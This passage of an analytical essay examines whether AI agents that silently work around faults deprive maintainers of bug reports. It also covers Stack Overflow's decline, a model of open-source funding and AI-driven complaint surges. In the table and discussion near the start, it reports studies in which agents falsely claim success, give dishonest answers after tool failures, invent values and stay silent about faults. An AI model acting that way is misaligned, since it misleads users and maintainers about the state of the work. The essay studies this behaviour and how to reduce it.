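A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether agents report faults directly to the owner or rely on users to pass them on. Suppose agents mention one fault in six to their users, about the rate Mehtiyev and colleagues found, and users pass on one in 20 of these, an invented figure. The owner then hears about one encounter in 120. If ten people's agents each meet the same fault in a rarely used form, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (119/120)¹⁰, or 8%. If the agents instead reported 16.4% of the faults directly, as they did when Gomez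 gave them only the tool, the chance would be 1 − 0.836¹⁰, or 83%.

Both figures hold only if each encounter is independent, which is doubtful for agents. Ten copies of one model with similar instructions may all report a fault or all stay silent, whereas ten people are likely to differ in patience, skill and public spirit. Sonnet, for example, mentioned pyflow's outdated command in 17 of 20 runs under one kind of bug report and in none of 20 under the other. A change to one widely used agent could therefore affect a large share of the reports an owner receives.

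The nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed drew attention to only 7% of the problems they met. AI agents would not need to report every fault to do better, but their reports would have to reach someone who could act on them.

### How much one sentence can change

Several of the experiments tested whether agents' silence about faults is fixed or can be changed by instructions. They added a sentence or a required format to the agent's instructions, or a policy document to its workspace.

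| Addition | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the code and list inconsistencies (Xu and Wu) | Codex CLI runs that named a conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| State "OK" or "FAILED" before answering (Sethi and colleagues) | Dishonest answers after a tool failure | 14.1% | 0.87% |
| Be open about what failed (Zhu and colleagues) | False claims of success | 22.8% | 9.3% |
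| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action (Zhu and colleagues) | False claims of success | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | False answers after a refusal of access | 15% | 6% |
| Never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | False answers after partial data | 38% | 40% |
| Check every result (Kraishan) | Wrong values treated as a problem | 60.6% | 59.6% |
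| Policy against cheating, added to a reporting tool (Gomez) | Runs in which the agent sent a report | 16.4% | 26.4% |

Instructions worked well when the agent could see evidence of a fault, but did little when the result looked normal. A value replaced by "REDACTED" is visibly unusable, and a model that has to write "OK" or "FAILED" must classify the value before answering. A model told never to invent a value, however, will still add up half a table if nothing shows that the other half is missing. General advice to check every result did not help either, although Kraishan tested it on only two closely related models.

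An agent that has worked around an error message or a missing folder has usually noticed the fault, because it had to change course. It then stays silent largely because nobody has asked it to report the fault. The coding agents could answer nearly all questions about their own work when asked, and Codex CLI reported conflicts in every run once it was instructed to. But Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none of their standard instructions covered what the model should do when a tool fails.

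Users have a harder time getting agents to notice plausible wrong answers, though the choice of model matters and some reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The most effective remedy, though, was often for the service's owner to return a clear error or publish the permitted values. But when agents don't notice a fault, the owner gets no report to prompt that change.

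A clear error message also has to suit its reader. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examined 3,001 messages from 150 servers that supply tools to agents. It studied steps that were correct advice for a developer but that the agent receiving them might be unable to carry out. An owner who wants to hear about faults could use the same message to tell agents where to report them.

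The evidence is thinnest on reports sent outside the user's own project. None of these experiments asked an agent to contact the maintainers of a real outside product, and in Gomez's simulation most runs ended without a report even when the agents had both a reporting tool and a policy. Some of that silence may be reasonable, since a user might not want an agent to write to strangers on their behalf, especially if the report would reveal private data or unfinished work. Systems that collect agents' reports and pass them to maintainers would have to address that objection. An agent could avoid it by telling the user in its closing message what is broken and where to report it.

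## Falling questions in software, and what they do to maintenance

If agents work around faults and seldom mention them, the people responsible for those faults should be receiving fewer messages. This is the fourth premise of the argument. Programming is the best field for checking it because programmers adopted AI early and had for years asked their questions on public websites, where anyone can count them.

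### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

In July 2026 programmers posted 1,442 new questions on Stack Overflow, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which draws on the site's public database. They had posted 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
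| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. People have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow has dropped much faster since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014, and Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, also puts the peak long before generative AI. The site's reputation for hostile moderation may be one reason. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Comparing 2022 with 2023 would therefore overstate ChatGPT's effect, because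 some of the decline would have happened anyway.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate the two. Two of these are the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, included because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. The other two are mathematics sites, included because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Activity on all five sites had followed similar paths during 2022, so a drop on Stack Overflow alone would suggest that ChatGPT was the cause.

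Their model describes the number of posts on each site in each week:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + *β* × treated

The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect for holidays and other events that affect them all. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the change in posting there beyond the change on the other sites. The estimate was −0.163, so Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts (1 − e^(−0.163)) over the next six months than expected from the comparison. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023.

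Posts include answers, which rarely tell a provider that someone is stuck. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, and the statistical evidence for that fall was weaker. But the researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and ChatGPT probably reduced questions on the mathematics sites slightly. They could not extend the comparison past mid-2023 because capable models were by then spreading in Russia and China and getting better at mathematics, so the other sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

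Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used different comparisons and also found a fall. They estimated that by March 2023 Stack Overflow was losing about a million visits a day, or 12% of its traffic. They also found that questions on its 50 most popular topics had declined markedly compared with the same weeks a year earlier.

Programming communities on Reddit did not shrink over the same months, even when they covered the same subjects. Burtch and colleagues attribute this to social ties, because people go to Reddit partly for company, while many go to Stack Overflow only for an answer. Since the researchers found no effect on Reddit in either direction, the missing questions had probably not moved there. But their data cover less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether those communities shrank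 later.

Most of the decline in Stack Overflow questions happened before coding agents arrived. The site received about 111,000 questions a month on average in 2022 and 17,938 in December 2024, a drop of 84%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, dates the coding-agent era from February 2025. Until then, programmers mostly used AI by pasting error messages into a chatbot or accepting suggestions as they typed. They still saw the errors, so they could have reported a faulty manual page even if they no longer needed to ask strangers about it. When an agent encounters the error instead, the programmer may never see it and so may not be able to report the fault, but programmers were already posting few public questions by the time agents spread.

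The decline probably also reinforced itself. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking. Learner reports in *Someone else's code* (FT Weekend Magazine, 2026) that the share of questions receiving a response has halved from around 80%. People have less reason to post a question if nobody is likely to answer it. Some of the later decline may therefore reflect people leaving one website, and programmers may have taken those questions to a colleague or a project's own issue tracker.

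### Which questions disappeared

How much providers lost depends on what they would have learned from the missing questions. Someone who asks how to write a loop in Python has usually missed or misunderstood the manual's explanation, but someone who asks why two tools fail when used together may well have found a fault.

The number of questions fell most for subjects where AI had plenty of material to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found especially large drops for Python and JavaScript. Among 69 topics linked to programming languages, those with more projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, tended to lose more posts. Burtch and colleagues found little change for subjects such as Docker and Amazon's cloud services, where answers often depend on how a company has set up its systems.

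Formal duplicates cannot explain much of the early 25% fall in activity, because they made up only an estimated 3% of posts. If ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions, the share of questions with negative scores should have dropped, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that it stayed level. But neither measure shows whether the missing questions would have been informative to a provider. Two questions with different code and wording can result from the same confusing page, and readers vote on whether a question is useful to them, which a well-written beginner's question can be.

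The early studies reached different conclusions about who stopped posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped users by how many posts they had made before, and found that posts from first-time posters fell by only about 8% relative to the other sites, while posts from people with one to 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth. Burtch and colleagues found that the average account age of people asking questions rose, and concluded that newer users were leaving. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since someone can hold an account for years before asking anything.

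Later data show a clear shift towards harder questions. For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade a sample of 54,600 questions about Python from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after. Basic questions averaged 33% before the release and made up about 7% by the end, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in subjects that people had already discussed at length, such as loops and text searches. The code that people included in their questions also became more complex.

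They conclude that AI has eroded easy, accessible knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists. But their figures are shares of a total that was falling sharply. If Python questions were typical of the whole site, about 17,000 of the 111,000 questions Stack Overflow received each month in 2022 were advanced (15%). In December 2025, about 1,800 of 3,314 were (54%). Advanced questions would then have fallen by nearly 90%, and basic ones by more than 99%.

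The same caution applies to an encouraging earlier result. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and a colleague, Li, of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as new if its topic labels had never appeared together before, usually a sign that someone is combining tools in an undocumented way. After ChatGPT's release, such questions rose by 3.9%, or roughly 1,672 a month. This suggests that at first people took their routine problems to ChatGPT and kept bringing unusual ones to the site. By July 2026, however, the whole site was receiving fewer questions a month than that increase.

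Even basic questions can be informative in bulk. If hundreds of people ask what the same setting does, the page that explains it is probably unclear. But a documentation team could learn this from the first few dozen questions and would miss little if the rest were never asked. The easy questions, which disappeared first, were therefore likely the least useful to providers. Losing the advanced questions, which disappeared later, matters more, but nobody has measured how many of them pointed to a fault.

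### Bug reports are harder to count

A fall in bug reports would be better evidence than a fall in questions, because bug reports go to people who can fix the bug. The most useful figure would be the number of reports per user before and after coding agents spread, but no one appears to have published it, either for software in general or for any large group of projects.

Open-source projects, which let anyone use and change their code, seldom know how many users they have, so it is hard to tell whether users are reporting bugs less often. Projects can count downloads, but automated systems download the same package repeatedly. If a project's downloads double while its bug reports stay level, it may have twice as many users who report half as often, or the same users with automated systems that download more often.

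The closest evidence comes from projects whose own developers adopted coding agents. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that issues, the problems and requests that people post on a project's tracker, fell on average from 29.6% to 19.2% of newly opened items. The rest were pull requests, which propose changes to the code.

Issues can lose share without becoming rarer, so that change need not mean people are fixing problems instead of reporting them. Suppose a project starts with 296 issues and 704 pull requests. If issues stay at 296 and pull requests rise to about 1,246, issues fall from 29.6% to 19.2% of the total. The study found no reliable change in the number of issues labelled as bugs. But it does not test whether users have stopped reporting problems, because it dates the change from when a project's developers started using agents, and many of the project's users will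 have started earlier or later.

The total number of bug reports has also become less informative because AI now writes some of them, occasionally so many that they overwhelm a project. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026, and found that AI increasingly discovers bugs by reading the source code. A project could therefore receive as many reports as ever while hearing less from its users. A program reading source code can find a mistaken calculation but is less likely to notice that a correct feature confuses people.

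The fourth premise therefore holds for public questions about programming. For bug reports, which matter more to the argument, it is still unproven.

### Tailwind's readers and its revenue

A maintainer can also lose sales, not just information, when people stop reading the documentation. Tailwind CSS is a free framework for designing web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, sells related products, and people find out about them from the documentation.

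Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes Tailwind's co-founder Adam Wathan as saying in January 2026 that traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. Revenue was down close to 80%. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning* reports that Wathan laid off three of the company's four engineers and blamed the effect of AI on the business. That left the three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee.

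The loss of readers can explain only part of the fall in revenue. If both figures cover the same period, the company kept 60% of its visits but only 20% of its revenue, so it earned a third as much per visit as before. *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, a later podcast interview by Startups for the Rest of Us, points to the company's reliance on one-time purchases, which means it has to keep finding new buyers. The interview's title suggests competition from AI as another cause, since people who can get an agent to design a page may not need to buy a design.

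According to the same interview, an earlier podcast episode in which Wathan spoke openly about the trouble accidentally turned things around. So the fall was reversible, at least for a well-known project whose difficulties made news. A small package with the same problem would be unlikely to get that kind of attention.

Tailwind had less money to pay people to fix faults, but nothing in Wathan's account suggests that its developers had stopped hearing about them.

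### A model of maintainers who lose their audience

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, turned this problem into an economic model. By vibe coding they mean building software with an AI agent that selects and assembles open-source packages, often without the user reading any documentation or dealing with the maintainers. The model works as follows:

1. Developers decide whether to build a package, which costs them time and effort. Once they have built it, they find out how good it is.
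2. They publish it only if the reward they expect is at least as large as the cost of publishing it.
3. Users choose among the published packages and tend to prefer better ones. They then use a package directly or through an AI agent.
4. Direct users bring the developer a reward, such as customers, reputation or a job offer. In the main version, users who go through an agent bring nothing.
5. New developers keep entering until the expected reward only just covers the cost of building a package.
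6. Developers also use published packages to build new ones, so a larger and better supply makes further software cheaper to write.

The share of users who go through an agent is

*v* = *ζ*^*θ* / (1 + *ζ*^*θ*).

Here *ζ* is how productive a package is through an agent compared with direct use, and *θ* is how readily users switch to the more productive option. If the two options are equally productive, *ζ* is 1 and half the users choose an agent. With *θ* at 3, one of the values Koren and colleagues prefer, an agent that makes a package 25% less productive attracts about 30% of users, and one that makes it a third more productive attracts about 70%. A moderate improvement in agents can therefore lead a large share of users to switch to them.

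The consequences depend on who adopts AI. In the model's short run, only developers do. They can build packages more cheaply, so more of them enter, and the average quality of published software rises. Users still visit the projects directly, so the reward stays the same.

In the long run users switch as well, and the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of what it was. The number of published packages falls in the same proportion. The number of developers who enter falls slightly further, to

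(1 − *v*)^*k*, where *k* = 1 + *β*(1/*σ* − 1/*θ*) / (1 − *β*/*γ*).

In this formula, *β* is the importance of existing software in making new software, *σ* is how easily one package can replace another, and a larger *γ* means packages differ less in quality. The preferred values are 1/3, 1.5 and 3, which make *k* equal to 1.125. If 70% of use goes through agents, the number of developers entering falls to 26% of its previous level, and the number of packages published falls to 30%. The average quality of a published package falls by only about 5%. Most of the harm in the model comes from packages not being built or published.

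AI also makes development cheaper, so it might seem that developers could manage on smaller rewards. Koren and colleagues work out how much smaller, again with 70% of use going through agents:

- Having the choice of an agent makes existing software 0.3^(−1/3), or about 1.49, times as productive to use.
- Existing software is only one of the inputs to a new package, with a weight of one third, so the cost of development falls to 1.49^(−1/3) of what it was. That is a saving of about 12%.
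- To keep as many developers entering as before, the reward per user must stay at or above 0.3^0.1, or 89%, of its old level. It can therefore fall by at most about 11%.
- If only direct users bring a reward, it falls by 70%.

To close that gap, users who go through agents would have to bring in at least 84% as much for maintainers as direct users do, or at least 84% of maintainers' rewards would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as music-streaming services pay for songs.

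### How well the model fits so far

The result depends most on the assumption that people who use agents bring maintainers no reward. That assumption fits Tailwind, whose customers came through its documentation, better than a project whose maintainers are on a company's payroll. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey which estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mainly through their employees' work. Some of the model's numbers also come from settings unlike open-source software. For example, the value for how easily one package can replace another comes from a study of video games.

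The model also keeps the cost of publishing a package fixed. The number of published packages is proportional to the reward divided by that cost. If the reward fell by 70% but agents also reduced the work of packaging and documenting software by 70%, developers would publish as many packages as before.

Something like this may be happening. *The Customer Is the Builder* tracks new packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Their annual growth rate fell by about 28 percentage points after December 2022, then rose by about 20 points after February 2025. If agents were already driving developers away, growth should have slowed further once agents spread. The acceleration also doesn't match the model's short run, in which developers build more packages but publish the same number. Easier publishing would explain it. But a count of new packages doesn't show whether anyone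 uses them or will still be maintaining them in two years.

Evidence on maintainers' rewards is mixed. Learner describes experiments by Koren and colleagues with six coding models. Downloads of the packages that the models recommended often rose sharply, but without the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. Learner gives no figures for downloads or engagement, so it's hard to tell how large the gap was. Koren told Learner that a developer who wants to be popular among humans might ask, "why should I write something that is only used by machines?"

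An earlier kind of AI tool had a different effect. Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, studied GitHub Copilot when it only suggested code as a programmer typed. Copilot fully supported the language Python but not R, so Batikas could compare 1,351 packages that existed in both. Copilot's availability raised downloads of the Python versions by about 10%. It also slightly raised engagement, as measured by the number of forks (copies that programmers make to change the code), which grew by about 3%.

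However, only the quarter of packages that other projects already relied on most gained more dependent projects. Similar models, asked to complete real code, suggested packages from that quarter 2.33 times as often as others. Batikas expects agents to have a stronger effect, because a person using Copilot still decided which packages a project would depend on, whereas an agent can add them itself. If so, obscure packages, which already depend on a single persistent reader to catch their faults, could attract fewer new users as well as fewer reports from each user.

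Maintenance of popular software shows no obvious decline. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) counted new releases of the 1,500 most-downloaded Python packages and found that the typical package had five or six a year from 2018 to 2025. But a release can contain anything from a major repair to a changed date, and popular packages are the least likely to run short of users or support. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) reports less favourable results, with 294 widely used projects completing a smaller share of their issues after 2025. It attributes this to large numbers of low-quality AI contributions taking up maintainers' time, which is a different problem from a lack of complaints.

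### Lost reward and lost information

Koren and colleagues mention that agents' users often don't report bugs, but their model doesn't depend on what bug reports contain. In the model, a package's quality is fixed once the developer has built it, so no fault appears later for a user to discover. Developers leave because they earn too little, and would leave just as quickly if they knew about every fault in their software. The argument about silent workarounds concerns maintainers who are willing to make repairs but don't know anything is wrong.

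The two losses can occur separately. Suppose a bank pays a team to maintain software that only the bank's programmers use. If those programmers start working through agents, the team's salaries don't change, but the team may stop hearing when an instruction is out of date. Tailwind had less money coming in, but there was no sign that its developers were short of reports. A volunteer who maintains a small package for strangers could lose both at once, because the volunteer learns from users' messages about faults and also that somebody cares about the work.

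The two losses also call for different remedies. Sharing subscription revenue would give a maintainer a reason to carry on, but the maintainer still wouldn't learn from it that an example in the manual fails. An agent could report that failure accurately, but the maintainer wouldn't be paid for the time needed to fix it and might not feel much appreciated. A maintainer who has suffered both losses would need both remedies.

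Lost reward is easier for an organisation to notice than a lack of complaints. The manager in Bhat and Guo's budget-cutting loop could mistake silence for good documentation, but a revenue drop of nearly 80% is hard to miss.

If maintainers have less time, each report is less likely to lead to a repair, which gives users less reason to send one. Reports may get less attention even when nobody has lost income. GitHub's interview *Inside the research* discusses a study in which open-source developers with access to Copilot wrote more code and did less project management. If less project management includes less time reading what users send in, which seems likely, some reports will go unread.

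### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A fall in questions and reports is not enough to identify its cause. Agents may be hiding faults, answering questions that never concerned a fault, or finding existing answers for people who would otherwise have repeated an earlier report. Maintainers may also have lost the reward that kept them working, so users no longer bother to write to them.

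Each year, inspectors could look for faults by checking a random sample of manual pages against the software they describe. Projects keep a dated history of every line, so the inspectors could work out when each fault appeared, as Fujii did with the faulty PostgreSQL query. They could then look up whether any user had reported it within, say, six months. The sample would have to include faults that projects had already repaired, or it would miss those that users had reported promptly.

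Suppose, with invented figures, that users had reported 20 out of 50 such faults in 2022 and only five out of 50 comparable ones in 2026. Either agents would be hiding the faults or people would have stopped reporting them for some other reason, such as a belief that nobody would respond. Fewer beginners asking about loops could not explain the drop, and neither could the disappearance of repeat reports, because one report is enough for a fault to count.

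The time between the report of a fault and its repair would help identify that other reason. If users report faults as promptly as before but repairs take longer, the trouble lies with the maintainers. They may have lost income or interest, or be overwhelmed by AI-written contributions.

| Explanation for fewer messages | Share of faults that at least one user reports | Time from report to repair |
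|---|---|---|
| Fewer people get stuck where there is no fault | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| People stop repeating earlier reports | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Agents hide faults from users | Falls | Little changed |
| Maintainers lose their reward | Unchanged at first, then falls | Rises |

The number of repeat reports could distinguish between the two explanations that look alike in the table. Repeat reports of the same fault would become rarer if agents were finding existing answers, but not if none of the missing questions were about faults. The method Liu and colleagues used on New York's trees would mislead here, because an agent can find an existing report only after someone has written one, so repeats could disappear while first reports arrived as quickly as ever.

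Comparing similar packages would help establish whether AI is the cause. Researchers could count bug reports per download in Batikas's pairs of Python and R packages and see whether they fell further in Python after Copilot arrived. Automatic downloads would matter less here, provided they grew at about the same rate in both languages. The result would apply only to the years when Copilot merely suggested code. To study agents, researchers would need to find projects whose users adopted agents at different times, and probably only the companies that run the agents know when users adopted them.

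Longer repair times don't necessarily mean worse maintenance, either. *From Conversation to Contribution* found that projects that adopted agents took substantially longer to resolve issues, but the number of issues they closed also rose from 40% of the number opened to almost 96%. If developers were using agents to clear old problems, each two-year-old issue they closed would have added two years to the total resolution time. A fairer test would measure how many of the issues opened in a given month were resolved within 90 days.

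## When AI makes complaining cheaper

Programmers post far fewer public questions than they did in 2022, but many public bodies are getting more complaints. AI is probably part of the reason for the increase, because it can write a formal letter in seconds for someone who might otherwise have given up. The argument's fourth premise, that complaints and questions have fallen as people have taken up AI, is therefore wrong for many institutions. The extra complaints would also weaken the rest of the argument if institutions learned from them about the faults that agents work around.

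### A search for overloaded services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call this kind of surge "agentic flooding" in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They define it as AI agents increasing the number or complexity of requests to a government service enough to put it under substantial strain. They use "AI agent" broadly, to include an ordinary chatbot with web search.

They looked for cases in 12 countries and in the same 13 areas of government in each, such as benefits, health and tax. A language model suggested 2,288 services that might have a problem. Models then gathered evidence on nearly all of these, and a human reviewer decided which to keep. A case had to meet three conditions:

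1. AI could plausibly make the service easier to use in some specific way, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
3. The government body or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and in the other 26 only outside sources such as news outlets did. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and both happened in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

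Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data cannot show that AI caused these surges or how common such surges are. They collected only positive cases, and just 25 of the 84 have figures for several years. Some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may find it easier to blame a new technology than its own staffing. The third condition can also lead to an undercount, because it excludes any surge that nobody has publicly linked to AI.

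In 87% of the cases, the main mechanism was that AI made text easy to produce. People nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves, and Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Agents may seldom do this, but officials would also find it hard to notice, because a form made up of short boxes looks the same whoever fills it in, unlike a long letter in a chatbot's style. This search would miss an agent that got past a broken form without reporting it, so the dataset is good evidence of extra complaints but very weak evidence about lost ones.

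### Rising caseloads in Britain

Several British ombudsmen, who investigate complaints that an organisation has failed to settle, have reported large increases. In August 2026 the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026) announced that complaints had risen by 33% in a year, more than double the previous year's increase. The rise was consistent across every service area, so a breakdown in one service could not explain it. It could be because AI has made complaining easier, or because a shortage of money has affected everything councils do.

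The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman considered more than 43,000 complaints in a year, over 14% more than the year before, according to Local Government Lawyer. The ombudsman's representatives told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that they could see the use of AI tools in their casework. They also named trust in public services and their quality as causes of rising demand.

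*Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reported in October that Rhondda Cynon Taf, a council in Wales, had also found that more of the complaints about its social services were probably written by AI. Staff are presumably judging by style, which can lead them to miss complaints written by AI or to attribute human ones to it. Complaints to The Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists a new law on renters' rights and greater awareness of those rights as causes alongside AI.

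The increase has even reached judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) counts 2,630 applications in England and Wales in the first half of 2026. At that rate the year's total would reach 5,260, up 44% from 3,647 in 2025. (The paper gives the increase as 36%, apparently because it divides by the average of the two years.) The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson find this striking if true, because judicial review is much harder to access than an ordinary complaints system. Numbers were also high in the mid-2010s, well before AI chatbots could help people file claims.

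These figures don't measure whether the new complaints have merit. The best evidence comes from the Housing Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints against social landlords. It investigated thousands more cases in 2025–26 than in the previous year and made 8,783 decisions. It upheld 62% of complaints, down from 71%, but part of the fall came from a change in method. Without that change, the share would have fallen from 68% to 65%.

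A mass of baseless complaints would have pulled the share upheld down much further. If the ombudsman decided 2,000 more cases than the year before, a fall from 68% to 65% would mean that it upheld about 1,100 of the extra 2,000, or 55%. These cases are not a fair sample of all tenants' complaints, since tenants have to complain to the landlord first and many weak complaints probably end there. The ombudsman did not mention AI when it announced the figures, so AI may have had little to do with the extra complaints.

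### Six million complaints in America

The largest numbers come from the *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that passes consumers' complaints on to banks and other financial companies.

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

The CFPB partly blames the rise in complaints on AI agents, which it believes help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious ones. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) summarises work by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly draft their complaints with ChatGPT. But complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

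About 90% of the growth since 2019 came from complaints about credit reports and similar records, which lenders, landlords and employers use to screen people. Credit-repair firms charge customers to get damaging entries removed, and some use the CFPB's complaint system to do it. Social media influencers tell their followers to try the same. One disputed debt can also produce several complaints, because the form lets a person name up to four companies at once, such as the three big credit bureaus and the lender.

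WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) suggests two other possible explanations: more people have heard of the agency, and people short of money cannot afford to overlook a wrongful charge.

Comparing products helps to separate these explanations. A chatbot can write about a bank account as easily as about a credit report, and people who know about the CFPB can complain to it about either. Compared with the average of the previous two years, monthly complaints in 2025 were up 182% for credit reports, 69% for current accounts and 38% for ordinary credit cards. AI, awareness and tight budgets may all have contributed to the smaller increases, but they don't explain why complaints about credit reports rose so much more. Credit-repair firms do, although they may be using AI themselves.

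Many of the complaints also seem to have been justified. Companies returned about 470,000 as suspected fraud, or 8% of those they received, and a single credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns. The three big bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with some relief other than money, such as a correction, up from 1.3 million the year before, according to a later CFPB statement. Both figures are uncertain, because companies interpreted the categories differently and some of the deleted entries may have been accurate. Still, the companies themselves report changing so many records that it seems unlikely that most of the complaints were baseless.

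### Bug reports and the end of a bounty

Open-source maintainers met the problem early, partly because some projects paid for reports. curl is a free data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. From 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a genuine security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the bounty in January 2026. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg put much of the blame on people who submitted whatever an AI tool had written.

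A bad report of this kind is hard to dismiss because it looks like a good one. It may name a real function, describe a plausible attack and include a convincing crash log. A maintainer then has to read the code closely to establish that the attack cannot work. This can take hours, even though the sender may have spent only a minute on the report.

AI has also found real bugs in curl. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults found with AI-based tools, and the developers made about 50 fixes as a result. By spring 2026, according to Stenberg, the project was getting far fewer worthless reports, but so many good ones that they took up hours of each day. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel, said that reports to its security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct.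 He also said that different people had begun to report the same bug, which had almost never happened before.

This improvement is evidence against the claim that AI mainly adds noise. But the people who send these reports go looking for bugs, often for money or professional credit, unlike users who run into a fault while trying to do something else.

### Claims for oneself and reports for others

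AI can prompt a person to complain about one problem while keeping them from complaining about another. At the housing office whose form doesn't save people's answers, a claimant's agent re-enters the lost answers, so the claimant never thinks about the form. The office then wrongly refuses the claim, which is worth £80 a week. The agent drafts an appeal and the claimant sends it. The office has an extra appeal to handle, but the claimant hasn't complained about the form.

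The agent affected the two complaints differently because it left the claimant little to gain from reporting the form, but £80 a week to gain from challenging the decision. The claimant's reason to report the form was the time it wasted, and the agent removed nearly all of that. The claimant can get the £80 a week only if the office changes its decision, and AI has made it much easier to ask. People therefore become more likely to make claims for themselves, and less likely to make reports that would mostly help later users unless the agent makes reporting almost effortless.

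The table sorts the ten cases that Schmitz and colleagues use as illustrations, together with others from this section and an earlier one.

| Case | What the sender wants | Does the sender still want it after a workaround? |
|---|---|---|
| German social court cases, Brazilian disability benefit | A payment | Yes |
| UK money claims, South Korean payment orders | Money that someone else owes | Yes |
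| Dutch objections to property valuations | A lower valuation | Yes |
| Australian freedom-of-information requests | A document | Yes |
| Consultations on UK local plans, German environmental assessments and Japanese energy policy | Influence on a decision | Yes |
| US challenges to voter registrations | Other people's removal from the electoral roll | Yes |
| US complaints about credit reports | A change to their own record | Yes |
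| Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman | Repairs or compensation | Yes |
| Reports to curl's bug bounty | A reward or credit, and sometimes just a repair | Yes, while there is a reward |
| Correction to PostgreSQL's manual | A correct page for the next reader | Only out of public spirit |

None of the ten illustrative cases is mainly a report meant to help later users. The full dataset also has ten surges in complaints to regulators and similar bodies, and some of those may include such reports. But the researchers' risk assessment fits the same pattern, because they expect flooding above all in services where a successful request brings money and where complicated rules used to keep people away.

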